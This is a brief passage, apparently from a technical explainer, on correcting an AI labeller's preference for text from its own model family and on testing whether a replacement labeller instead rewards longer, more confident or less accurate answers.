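Nobody has yet run this test on a correction for family preference, but replacing A with D in the worked example carries the same risk. D might remove the eight-point advantage for A's text but favour confident answers more strongly than A does. Training a small chat model on each labeller's choices for the same pairs would show whether switching labellers made the answers longer, more confident or less accurate.
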